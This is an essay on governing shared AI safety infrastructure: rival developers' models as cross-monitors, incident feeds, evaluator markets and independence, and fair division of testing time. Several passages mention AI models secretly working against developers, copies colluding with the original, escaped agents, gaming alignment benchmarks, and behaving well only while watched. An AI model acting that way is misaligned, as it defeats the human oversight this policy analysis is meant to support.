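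### Having rivals' models check the work

Under one proposal, developers' AI systems would monitor one another's most critical work. Each developer would use its own model as the main monitor and a competitor's as a second. If a model is secretly working against its developer, another copy of it may be a poor monitor, because the copy may have the same flaw or cooperate with the original. Supporters also hope that outside monitors would make it harder for a few people inside one company to use its AI to seize power.

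The benefit of using two monitors depends on how different they are. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they miss them independently, only 1% get past both. If half of each monitor's misses are actions hidden too well for either to catch, and the other misses are independent, a little over 5% get past both. Models that learned from similar data, or from each other's answers, are likely to miss some of the same actions.

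A second monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 2%. For a developer whose agents take a million actions a day, that means about 20,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and someone has to investigate them.

Secrecy is the main obstacle. The monitored developer doesn't want a competitor to see its code or research plans, and the competitor doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, because anyone who had them could run or copy the model. The proposal therefore puts both the model and the material it checks on a server run by a third party. The competitor instructs its model to help only with spotting catastrophic actions, and the monitored developer sends the model the work to check.

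The competitor also needs assurance that nobody is using its model for ordinary research or training on its answers, which would be distillation again. One suggestion is for the developer to give a zero-knowledge proof that it is using the model only for monitoring. Such a proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But someone would have to define "only for monitoring" precisely enough for a machine to check, which is hard because reviewing code for sabotage looks a lot like reviewing it for errors.

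Limiting the monitor's output to "alarm" or "no alarm" would help, because a competitor would learn little from it. Investigators need to know the reason for an alarm, however, so someone neutral would have to read the longer explanation. The server would also hold one company's secret code and another's weights, which would make it a very attractive target for a thief or an escaped agent.

No such monitoring system is known to be operating. A developer could get part of the benefit more simply, without exchanging secrets, by running someone else's open-weight model as a monitor on its own machines. That model might be weaker than the agents it checks, and the developer could switch it off without anyone else knowing.

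### Reading, acting and oversight

A common feed needs separate rules for reading it and acting on it. A developer that can browse every report learns who its competitors' customers are and what those customers are trying to do. It usually needs only to check whether one of its own accounts matches a report. Cryptographic methods let companies find the entries they share without revealing the rest to one another. The Global Network Initiative suggests further limits for shared databases, such as preventing bulk downloads, storing less data and flagging unusual use.

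GIFCT's rule that each member decides for itself would also suit AI developers, provided they really investigate. A flag could trigger a closer look instead of a ban, and developers could require more evidence before banning a user than before slowing their requests. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, a developer might suspend an account before investigating. The user would then need a quick way to challenge the suspension.

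Douek proposes that appeals should be as centralised as removals, so that someone who wins on one platform doesn't have to repeat the case on the others. For AI accounts, a successful appeal would have to correct the shared record and reach every developer that had relied on it. Telling users exactly why a developer flagged them may help real abusers avoid detection, so an independent reviewer might have to see evidence that the user can't.

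Developers could run the feed together and check one another, but they share an interest in hiding embarrassing mistakes and keeping out new competitors. A government could be more independent of the companies, but it might use the feed to watch critics or journalists. A similar fear arose in 2016 over a central database of terrorist images, when a technology executive predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of it.

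Outside audits help only if the auditors have access to enough information. The Global Network Initiative arranged human rights audits of technology companies, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed data sharing with the American government that those audits had missed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned as a result.

Auditors also need metrics that reflect accuracy. Douek points out that reporting the number of hashes members add rewards them for adding more, whether or not the hashes are accurate. Reporting the number of banned accounts has the same problem. An auditor could instead submit cases known to be harmless or abusive and measure how often developers misclassify them, or recheck a random sample of past bans.

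Rechecking a shared entry requires the original evidence, which privacy rules may require companies to delete. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) sometimes withdraw a hash because they no longer have the material it came from, and nobody can reconstruct that material from the hash. A shared AI monitoring feed would have the same problem with users' conversations. Its operator could keep the evidence behind each exclusion until the time for an appeal and an audit has passed, and delete everything else sooner.

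## The case for and against leaving it to the market

Private contracts already supply much of this infrastructure. Irregular sells cyber tests, Accenture sells evaluators' time, and a developer that dislikes one supplier can look for another. A market can keep a facility intact, so the case for leaving it to the market depends on whether competing suppliers would run it better than a government or a group of users.

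### Why competition might work

A supplier that has to win customers has a reason to improve. This matters in AI testing because a good test can become too easy within months. A new firm with a better idea needs only one customer to start, whereas a committee of developers has to agree before it can replace a test. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Andrew Freedman argues that independent experts can keep pace with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification of AI systems.

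Prices can direct scarce testing time to the developers who need it most. Suppose a staffed test range has one free week. Developer A has a new model that may be much better at hacking, and each week of delay costs it $3 million. Developer B wants an updated score for its advertising, which it values at $200,000. An auction would give the week to A, whereas a queue would give it to whoever asked first. High prices also attract new suppliers, and a surcharge for rush jobs would encourage developers to book earlier instead of giving testers only two or three days before a release.

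Rival facilities offer some protection against a shared failure. If one has to pause its tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, developers can use another.

Customers can also punish bad work by switching suppliers at the end of a contract, while a dissatisfied member of a joint facility has to win a vote. This argument works only if bad suppliers lose business faster than a committee or ministry would reform them.

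### Licensed private regulators

In an ordinary market, a developer can choose not to buy any tests. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market that developers couldn't opt out of, an idea they developed further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes companies must achieve, license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits, would compete to find the best way of achieving those outcomes. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might develop technology that lets it alter the cars' algorithms. Regulators could also impose requirements on their clients and fine them.

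The obvious danger is that companies will hire the most lenient regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023) models how government payments affect this, assuming that companies and regulators gradually copy whatever is most profitable. Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch works badly. Suppose thorough checks cost a regulator $1 million a year and each catch earns it $2 million (invented figures). Once companies learn to comply, a thorough regulator earns no more bounties and loses $1 million a year until it cuts back on checks, which makes cheating profitable again. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. That gives a thorough regulator a steady income, but the government still has to discover what regulators missed.

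American lawmakers have taken up a milder version. In the model that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, the government sets safety standards and licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to check AI systems against them. Developers opt in to gain public trust and some legal clarity. Several states have adopted parts of the idea:

- Illinois requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, under a law that its governor signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, adds that the law has rules on auditors' independence, experience and access to materials.
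- California enacted two laws in September. One sets criteria for designating verification organisations. The other creates a registry of auditors, and from 2029 nobody outside it may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, Fathom announced.
- Virginia's original bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), would have written rules for verification organisations into state law. The version that the governor signed in April only orders a study, as Fathom (2026) explains.

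A federal discussion draft comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. According to DLA Piper, the government would license verification organisations, and large developers would hire them for audits. Developers would still choose their own auditor.

OpenAI supported California's laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because separate state laws could create inconsistent rules while national and international standards are still developing.

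### Whether buyers can judge a test

Customers can punish a careless tester only if they can recognise one. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a careful tester misses 10% of these flaws while a careless one misses 50%. If each tests eight models a year, the careful tester has a 92% chance of missing nothing and the careless one has a 66% chance, so in most years their records would look the same. It would take about 45 tests, or more than five years, before the careless tester had a 90% chance of missing at least one flaw, and by then the models and the tests would have changed several times.

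The calculation also assumes that everyone can agree on what a flaw is. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the state of the science. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) says that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the evaluator Cotra (2026) makes the sharpest version of this criticism, arguing that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Cotra thinks developers and outside investigators have to produce much more evidence about the risks and which precautions work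 before auditors can check compliance with a standard.

More access alone won't solve this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

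Developers can judge a test better than most people because they have the logs and specialists. Even so, none of Irregular's four clients is known to have noticed the open internet connection while its tests were running. Governments, customers and bystanders usually see only the final report.

Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and concedes that it fell short of this ideal, because METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

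### Who chooses the tester and controls the report

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. These companies have good reasons to want to know privately what is wrong with their models, but they would also like the public reports to be reassuring. A market could therefore give developers honest findings while the public gets flattering ones, which makes control over publication especially important.

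In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person said that evidence about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

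Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could say when OpenAI had made large cuts.

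A week later, Anthropic announced its terms for six METR researchers. It can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

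A defender of the market can point out that Anthropic's terms improved within weeks, without a new law or a vote. However, the best terms went to METR, a nonprofit with an established reputation. New firms, which competition depends on, have the least independence because they need Anthropic's approval for their reports. A ban on working at two developers at once would also prevent comparisons like METR's assessment of four companies in one exercise.

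Having other business with the company it evaluates can make an evaluator more cautious. Stanciuc reports that Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it, also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

### When someone else bears the harm

Even a developer that can judge tests perfectly may prefer a bad one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage. A thorough test always finds the flaw, a quick one never does, and the thorough test costs $1 million more. Fixing the flaw delays the release, at a cost of $20 million. Counting everyone's gains and losses, and in millions of dollars, the thorough test is worth

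0.2 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 15

Now let s be the share of the damage that the developer has to pay for. The developer's own gain from the thorough test is

0.2 × (100s − 20) − 1

This is positive only if s is more than 25%. A developer that pays for a tenth of the damage loses $3 million by testing thoroughly, so it does better to hire the careless tester. The careless tester then gains business, although market competition was supposed to make it lose business.

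The same problem affects prices. Developers bid for testing time according to what a test is worth to them, so they may bid little to test a model that mainly endangers other people.

Bad publicity raises s somewhat. The incidents of 2026 embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic, and both tightened their testing afterwards. But developers may not expect publicity for failures that only they know about.

### Room for several suppliers

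There were few outside evaluators to choose from in 2023. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a non-exhaustive list of six that worked on the largest risks, and warned about their limited diversity and races to the bottom. The field has grown since. Anthropic alone now works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

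There are still few large customers. Suppose six developers each buy four major cyber tests a year at $5 million apiece. Each test costs $1 million to run, and a capable supplier also has fixed costs of $30 million a year. The 24 tests leave $96 million to cover fixed costs, enough for three suppliers. If competition pushes the price down to $3 million, only $48 million is left, enough for one. Price competition could therefore eliminate the rival facilities meant to protect developers from a common failure. Even if three suppliers survived, each would have two customers on average and would be reluctant to upset either, since losing one would halve its revenue.

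Even with money for staff and computers, a new supplier also needs the client's consent to examine versions of a model saved during training. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, reports that evaluators want this access because finished models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave well only while testers are watching. By comparing saved versions, evaluators could find out when a worrying behaviour began.

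The market for simpler work is larger. Banks, hospitals and software companies need someone to test the AI products they use, and that testing doesn't require access to a developer's most secret models.

### Repairing the market

Disclosure duties could help people judge tests. A law could require developers to publish who tested a model, who paid and on what terms, along with the result of every test they commissioned. Otherwise a developer could commission several tests and publish only the best result. If it hired three testers who each independently had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would miss it. Evaluators can also disclose how much a client removed from their report. In its four-company report, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Disclosure improves the market without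 replacing it, because developers and testers still choose each other.

**Liability** also fixes this by making developers pay for more of the damage. In the example above, courts would have to raise the developer's share above 25%. That would be hard when victims can't tell whose model attacked them, and impossible when the damage is more than four times what the company can pay.

**Insurance** adds a customer for AI testing that loses money when a test is wrong. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that hasn't passed a strict test. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they funded electrical equipment testing at the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. This is still a market solution, but developers will buy little cover unless they face liability or a legal duty to insure. Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on, and one flaw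 in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once.

**Pooled fees** go further. Developers pay into a common fund that pays the testers, so no single developer can threaten a tester's income. Testers can still compete for the fund's contracts. But the fund needs collective rules, whether agreed by the developers or imposed by a government, for setting each developer's contribution, dealing with those who don't pay and deciding which work to buy.

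**Random assignment** stops developers from choosing their testers. The best evidence for it comes from a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

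The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't all be attributed to random assignment. Rechecking was also relatively easy because a second team could measure the same chimney, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Testers who can't win clients by doing better work also have less reason to improve, unless the most accurate ones get more assignments.

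Random assignment of evaluators to developers is a collective rule, because someone has to approve the evaluators, run the draw and stop developers from refusing the result. Developers would have to admit evaluators they hadn't chosen, some of whom might have worked for a competitor the year before, so the scheme would also need common rules on confidentiality.

### What a market can supply well

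Markets work best here when buyers can check the quality of what they buy and would suffer most of the harm if it failed. Only some parts of each of the three resources meet both conditions.

| Resource | A market can supply it well | Needs rules that bind every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sandboxes | Computing power, isolation software, specialist staff, private tests before a formal one, spare capacity | Secret question sets, common scoring, public verdicts on a model's safety |
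| Incident-sharing channels | Secure hosting, software for sorting reports, investigators for hire | Reports of a developer's own failures |
| Monitoring infrastructure | Log storage, detection software, outside help with watching a developer's own agents | Shared records about users, outside checks on the developer |

Incident reports are harder to buy and sell than evaluations or monitoring, because the company with the most useful report often has the most to lose by revealing it. Buyers also can't tell what a report is worth until they have read it, and then they have no reason to pay.

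Not all the parts in the right-hand column need a public or jointly owned operator. A private firm under contract, or a firm owned by its users, could hold the secret questions or run the reporting channel, provided that no single client could change the rules or dismiss the operator for an unwelcome result.

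## The case for and against equal shares

In a market, testing time goes to whoever will pay most, so a small developer may get none when it needs testing most. Giving every developer an equal share would prevent that. But a "share" can mean a share of ownership, access, votes or costs, and a good argument for dividing one of these equally may not justify dividing another equally.

### What the shares are shares of

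Suppose six developers use a test range that runs for 48 weeks a year and costs $12 million. With equal ownership, each holds a sixth of the company that owns the range. With equal access, each gets eight weeks a year. With equal votes, each has one of the six votes on the rules, and with equal cost, each pays $2 million. The developers can choose any of these without the others.

A university team that studies AI agents may have a strong case for equal access but could not pay an equal share of the cost. A country with no large AI company has no model to test, so it would have no use for eight weeks on the range, but it may reasonably want a vote on which dangers the tests cover. A developer that pays for most of the range may accept equal access for everyone but refuse to let the other five outvote it on how to spend its money.

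Equal access also has to be measured in some unit, such as hours or number of tests. If one developer's model takes four times as long as another's to finish a task, equal hours allow it only a quarter as many tests. Equal access works well for incident reports, which any number of developers can read. It works less well for monitoring feeds, which reveal information about competitors' users, and for secret test sets, which give less precise results when split.

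### The fairness case

If nobody has done anything to earn a larger share of a facility, anyone who wants more than an equal share should have to give a reason. This argument is strongest for new or publicly funded facilities and weaker where one party has already done the work, as Irregular did when it wrote its own tests.

Equal access also protects those who would otherwise be outbid. Garrido-Merchán points out that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters needed to train the most advanced models. The public programmes National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe pool computing power so that many more people can use it. Researchers without a rich employer could use a pooled test range in the same way, and a small developer would get as many attempts at a public test as a large one.

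However, equal shares protect only those who get a share. If six developers divide a range equally among themselves, nothing is left for a seventh developer or a university team.

Equal shares may not benefit bystanders either. If one developer has a model that might be able to shut down a hospital's computers, and the other five have modest chatbots, equal shares would put five-sixths of the testing time into the models that least need it. Safety is a reason to give the most dangerous model the most time, even though equal time is fairer to the developers.

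### Dworkin's auction

Identical shares can also be wasteful, because people want different things. *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected identical shares because they ignore what each person wants. He also rejected making everyone equally satisfied, because people whose ambitions require more resources would take the most, regardless of what everyone else would have to give up.

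Dworkin's alternative, published in 1981, starts with shipwreck survivors on an island that has plenty of resources and no owner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes an auctioneer who gives each survivor the same number of tokens, divides the resources into lots and prices each one. The survivors then choose what they would buy. If several people want the same lot, or nobody wants it, the auctioneer changes the prices and tries again, until every lot has exactly one buyer.

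The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Everyone had the same tokens and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another bundle could have bought it.

Suppose a test range has two weeks free just before the main release season and ten quiet weeks later. Developers A and B have 100 tokens each. A wants to test before releasing its model, and B wants plenty of time for research. At 50 tokens for an early week and 10 for a quiet one, A buys both early weeks and B buys all ten quiet ones. Neither wants to swap. Giving each developer one early week and five quiet ones would also pass the envy test, but both would be worse off.

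Dworkin thought the envy test was too weak by itself. In one of his examples, somebody turns everything on the island into plovers' eggs and claret and gives each survivor an identical bundle. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, but a survivor who hates both foods has a fair complaint. If a facility offered every developer the same number of weeks of testing, but only for hacking, a developer worried about biological risks would have a similar complaint.

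Unlike the cash auction for testing time, the token auction gives a rich developer no advantage, provided nobody can buy tokens with money. Because tokens have no other use, a developer that would not pay for testing may as well spend them on it. But that developer will still choose the tests it likes best, which may be the ones most likely to produce a good score.

Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work, and that there is no conceptual connection between the auction and the envy test. In the example above, passing the envy test depends largely on the equal tokens. If A had started with 150 tokens and B with 50, an auction could still have found a buyer for every week, but B would probably have preferred A's bundle. Heath also argues that the auction needs highly idealised conditions. A facility with a few clients and a few weeks to sell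 falls far short of them, since there may be no set of prices at which every week has exactly one buyer.

### An auction for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) applies Dworkin's idea to AI agents that act on people's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect these agents to trade with one another in linked digital markets, which they call "sandbox economies" (not evaluation sandboxes). They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people with weaker assistants could fall behind.

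One proposal would give every user the same amount of a virtual currency. The users' agents would then bid for a common pool of resources, such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and high-priority slots for running tasks. The result would pass the envy test if no user preferred another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets don't guarantee a fair contest. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other protection. A fair rule can also reduce total benefit, and economists measure this loss as the difference between the greatest achievable total and the total under the rule.

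Fake identities are another problem, because one person with a thousand accounts could collect a thousand allowances. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. Developers could similarly cheat by registering subsidiaries, so an equal-share rule should treat companies under common ownership as one.

The paper proposes a design but does not report a trial of it. Its auction would suit a test facility better than an incident-sharing channel, since developers don't need to compete to read a warning.

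### When there is only one item

Now suppose only one week is available, and developers A and B both want it. Each has 100 tokens and no other use for them. Both will want to buy at any price up to 100 tokens and neither can pay more, so no price leaves exactly one buyer. Whoever misses out will prefer the other's position. This is the simplest case in which the envy test fails, and no other auction design with equal tokens would fix it.

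**Rotation** helps if there will be more weeks to share. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) distinguishes fairness in each round from fairness over all the rounds. If A gets the free week in odd months and B gets it in even ones, one party envies the other every month, but by the end of the year each has had six weeks. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) aims for fair results from repeated assignments without lotteries or money. It also describes earlier work showing that, for two parties and a fixed, even number of rounds, there are sequences that leave neither party envious at the end.

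The value of a turn depends on when it falls. A slot in March is of little use to a developer that finishes its model in June, and developers rarely know their release dates a year ahead. Letting them swap turns would help, though everyone may want the same few weeks.

A **lottery** works even when there is only one round. The loser gets nothing, but both parties had the same chance. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) treats this as fair when there is one item, because someone has to go without. If there are two similar items, a lottery for the pair is still fair before the draw, but the loser can complain that each party could have had one. *On Interim Envy-Free Allocation Lotteries* (2021) likewise notes that a lottery for everything gives no party reason to envy another before the draw, yet is hardly fair.

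The organiser of a lottery can avoid such lopsided results. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) describes a procedure that passes the envy test exactly before the draw and nearly passes it afterwards, meaning that any remaining envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other party's bundle. With seven equally good weeks and two developers, for instance, the winner would get four weeks and the loser three.

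Lotteries can still be expensive. In the earlier cash auction, the free week was worth $3 million to A and $200,000 to B. Tossing a coin for it produces an average value of $1.6 million, so the price of fairness is $1.4 million compared with giving the week to A.

**Side payments** avoid this loss. If A takes the week and pays B t million dollars, A ends up with 3 − t million and B with t million. A does not envy B as long as 3 − t is at least t, so t can be at most 1.5. B would get 0.2 − t in A's place, so B does not envy A as long as t is at least 0.1. Any payment between $100,000 and $1.5 million passes the envy test, and the week still goes to the developer that values it most.

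An outside sponsor, such as a government, could pay instead. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves a limit on the subsidy needed. If no single item is worth more than $1 to anybody, the sponsor can eliminate envy by paying each party at most $1, and at least one party needs nothing. With six developers and no week worth more than $3 million to any of them, the sponsor would therefore have to pay at most $15 million. The result also covers items that some parties want and others would pay to avoid, such as hosting dangerous tests.

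The proof assumes that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. The two halves of a test network are worth more together than separately, so a sponsor would have to treat the network as one item for the proof to apply.

Side payments are also an odd solution for safety testing, because they reward the developer that goes without testing. B receives money and may release an untested model. Developers that don't really need the week might also ask for it in the hope that someone will pay them to withdraw.

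### Splitting the bill

Splitting the cost equally can break up a shared facility that everyone would benefit from keeping, even though it looks like the simplest rule. Suppose three developers need test ranges of different sizes. Building alone, the small developer would spend $2 million, the middle one $5 million and the large one $11 million. The large range can serve all three at no extra cost, so together they need to spend only $11 million.

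If three developers split the $11 million cost of a shared range equally, each pays $3.67 million. The small developer can build its own range for $2 million, so it leaves. The other two would then pay $5.5 million each. The middle developer can build its own for $5 million, so it leaves too, and the large developer pays the full $11 million alone. The three spend $18 million in total, when they could have shared one range for $11 million.

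Economists call this an airport problem, because airlines that share a runway are in the same position. The largest plane determines how long the runway must be, and smaller planes can use it at no extra cost. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, surveys the solutions. The best known divides the facility into parts and splits the cost of each part equally among those who need it:

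- All three developers need the first $2 million of the range, so each pays $0.67 million.
- The middle and large developers need the next $3 million, so each pays $1.5 million.
- Only the large developer needs the last $6 million, so it pays all of that.

The small developer therefore pays $0.67 million, the middle one $2.17 million and the large one $8.17 million. Each pays less than it would to build alone, and no pair would save money by leaving to build together. For example, the small and middle developers together pay $2.83 million, while a range for the two of them would cost $5 million.

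Littlechild and Owen (1973) showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that this rule for landing charges gives the same answer as the Shapley value, a general method for dividing joint costs or gains. Under the Shapley value, each developer pays the amount its arrival would add to the cost if developers joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

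| Order of arrival | Small pays | Middle pays | Large pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, middle, large | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Small, large, middle | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Middle, small, large | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle, large, small | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Large, small, middle | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Large, middle, small | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **2.17** | **8.17** |

The rule also benefits outsiders who join. If a university team joins and needs only a $0.5 million range, it pays a quarter of that, $125,000, and everyone else's bill falls slightly.

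The Shapley value is not the only way to keep the three developers together. Thomson notes that people often start from equality, but that "what should be equated is not always clear". Under each of these rules, no developer or pair of developers gains by leaving:

| What the rule tries to make equal | Small pays | Middle pays | Large pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, as far as possible without anyone gaining by leaving | 2 | 3 | 6 |
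| The fraction each pays of its cost alone | 1.22 | 3.06 | 6.72 |
| Payments for each part of the range, among those who need it (Shapley) | 0.67 | 2.17 | 8.17 |
| Savings, as far as possible without paying anyone to join | 0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The small developer pays $2 million under one version of equality and nothing under another. Keeping everyone in rules out an equal split of the bill, but it doesn't determine which of these four to choose. The developers would have to negotiate that or accept somebody else's decision.

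All four calculations assume that the operator knows what each developer needs. If the middle developer falsely claimed to need only the small range, the Shapley rule would cut its bill from $2.17 million to $0.67 million. The operator could discourage false claims by letting developers use only the parts they pay for. The calculations also assume that extra users don't crowd the range and that the large range does everything the small ones would. The last assumption fails for a developer that wants biology tests, because a larger hacking range doesn't provide them.

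### Equal shares within a jointly run facility

An equal-share rule determines who gets what, while collective governance is a way of making and changing such rules, so the two don't really compete. Developers that run a range together can vote to give everyone eight weeks. A private owner could offer its clients the same terms, and a government could require them.

Two of the principles that Garrido-Merchán takes from Elinor Ostrom help show which kinds of equality suit joint control. The first is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. Equal access is compatible with this if users can revise the access rules. The second is that what members contribute should match what they get. Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons is unstable if its burdens are unrelated to its benefits, and the equal split of the $11 million bill failed for that reason.

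Equal ownership can threaten joint control. Under American law, a co-owner of land can usually ask a court to divide it or order a sale. If each developer had a similar right over a shared range, any one of them could break it up. The developers could avoid this by giving the range to a company or nonprofit whose members can leave but can't take the machines with them.

A collectively run range could also combine equal and unequal shares. Its members might guarantee each of six developers six weeks a year and charge them by the Shapley rule. That would leave 12 of the 48 weeks for outside researchers and urgent tests of unusually dangerous models. Somebody would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to qualify, and developers might be reluctant to nominate their own.

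## What collective governance consists of and when it works

Developers sharing a test range would have to make many decisions, including which models get the urgent weeks. Under collective governance, those who depend on the range make such decisions together, following agreed procedures. This is easy to confuse with several other arrangements.

One is **open access**, which has no rules. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture that any herder could use. Each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage, so the herds grow until they ruin the grass. Garrido-Merchán points out that this describes open access, whereas the shared pastures Elinor Ostrom studied had limited membership and grazing rules.

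Under **joint ownership with vetoes**, each owner can block any use of the resource. In a **private club**, members decide together but have no obligations to outsiders, even those affected by their decisions. Under **state control**, officials set the rules, and users can only lobby them.

Six developers that ran a range alone would be a club. Hospitals and power companies also depend on the range, because they suffer if a dangerous model passes its tests or escapes during them. A board that gives them votes comes closer to collective governance. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 projects that invited the public to help shape AI systems. The vast majority of the projects only consulted people, usually on narrow details.

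### Ostrom's principles on one test range

Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, alpine pastures and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries. In 1990 she listed eight features that the long-lasting arrangements tended to share. A hypothetical cyber test range can illustrate what these features would mean for AI. Six developers each have one seat on its eight-member board. Hospitals and power companies choose the seventh member, and independent security researchers choose the eighth.

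| Principle | A possible rule for the range | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the members, of what they share (machines, tasks, logs) and of what stays private (model weights) | Contractors and subsidiaries get in, and nobody knows who has seen the secret tasks |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs that match benefits | Fees depend on use, and booking rules change before major releases | Members that pay for weeks they can't use leave |
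| People affected by the rules can help change them | All eight members vote on changes | Rules written for chatbots still apply to agents that run for days |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Staff check every outside connection and publish each member's number of attempts to the board | One developer secretly takes extra attempts, and others copy it |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then lost weeks, then suspension | Expulsion is the only penalty, so the board never uses it |
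| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator rules on a disputed score within three days | The dispute outlasts the model |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | Governments allow the members to agree on safety rules | Lawyers tell the members not to meet |
| Nested layers | Developers run routine tests themselves, the range runs the dangerous ones, and a wider body sets containment standards | The board spends its meetings on minor repairs |

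One argument for graduated sanctions is that expelling a member raises costs for the others. If six developers split a $12 million bill equally, expelling one raises each remaining member's share from $2 million to $2.4 million, which gives them a reason to overlook offences. Taking away a week of the offender's testing time costs the others nothing and lets them use that week themselves.

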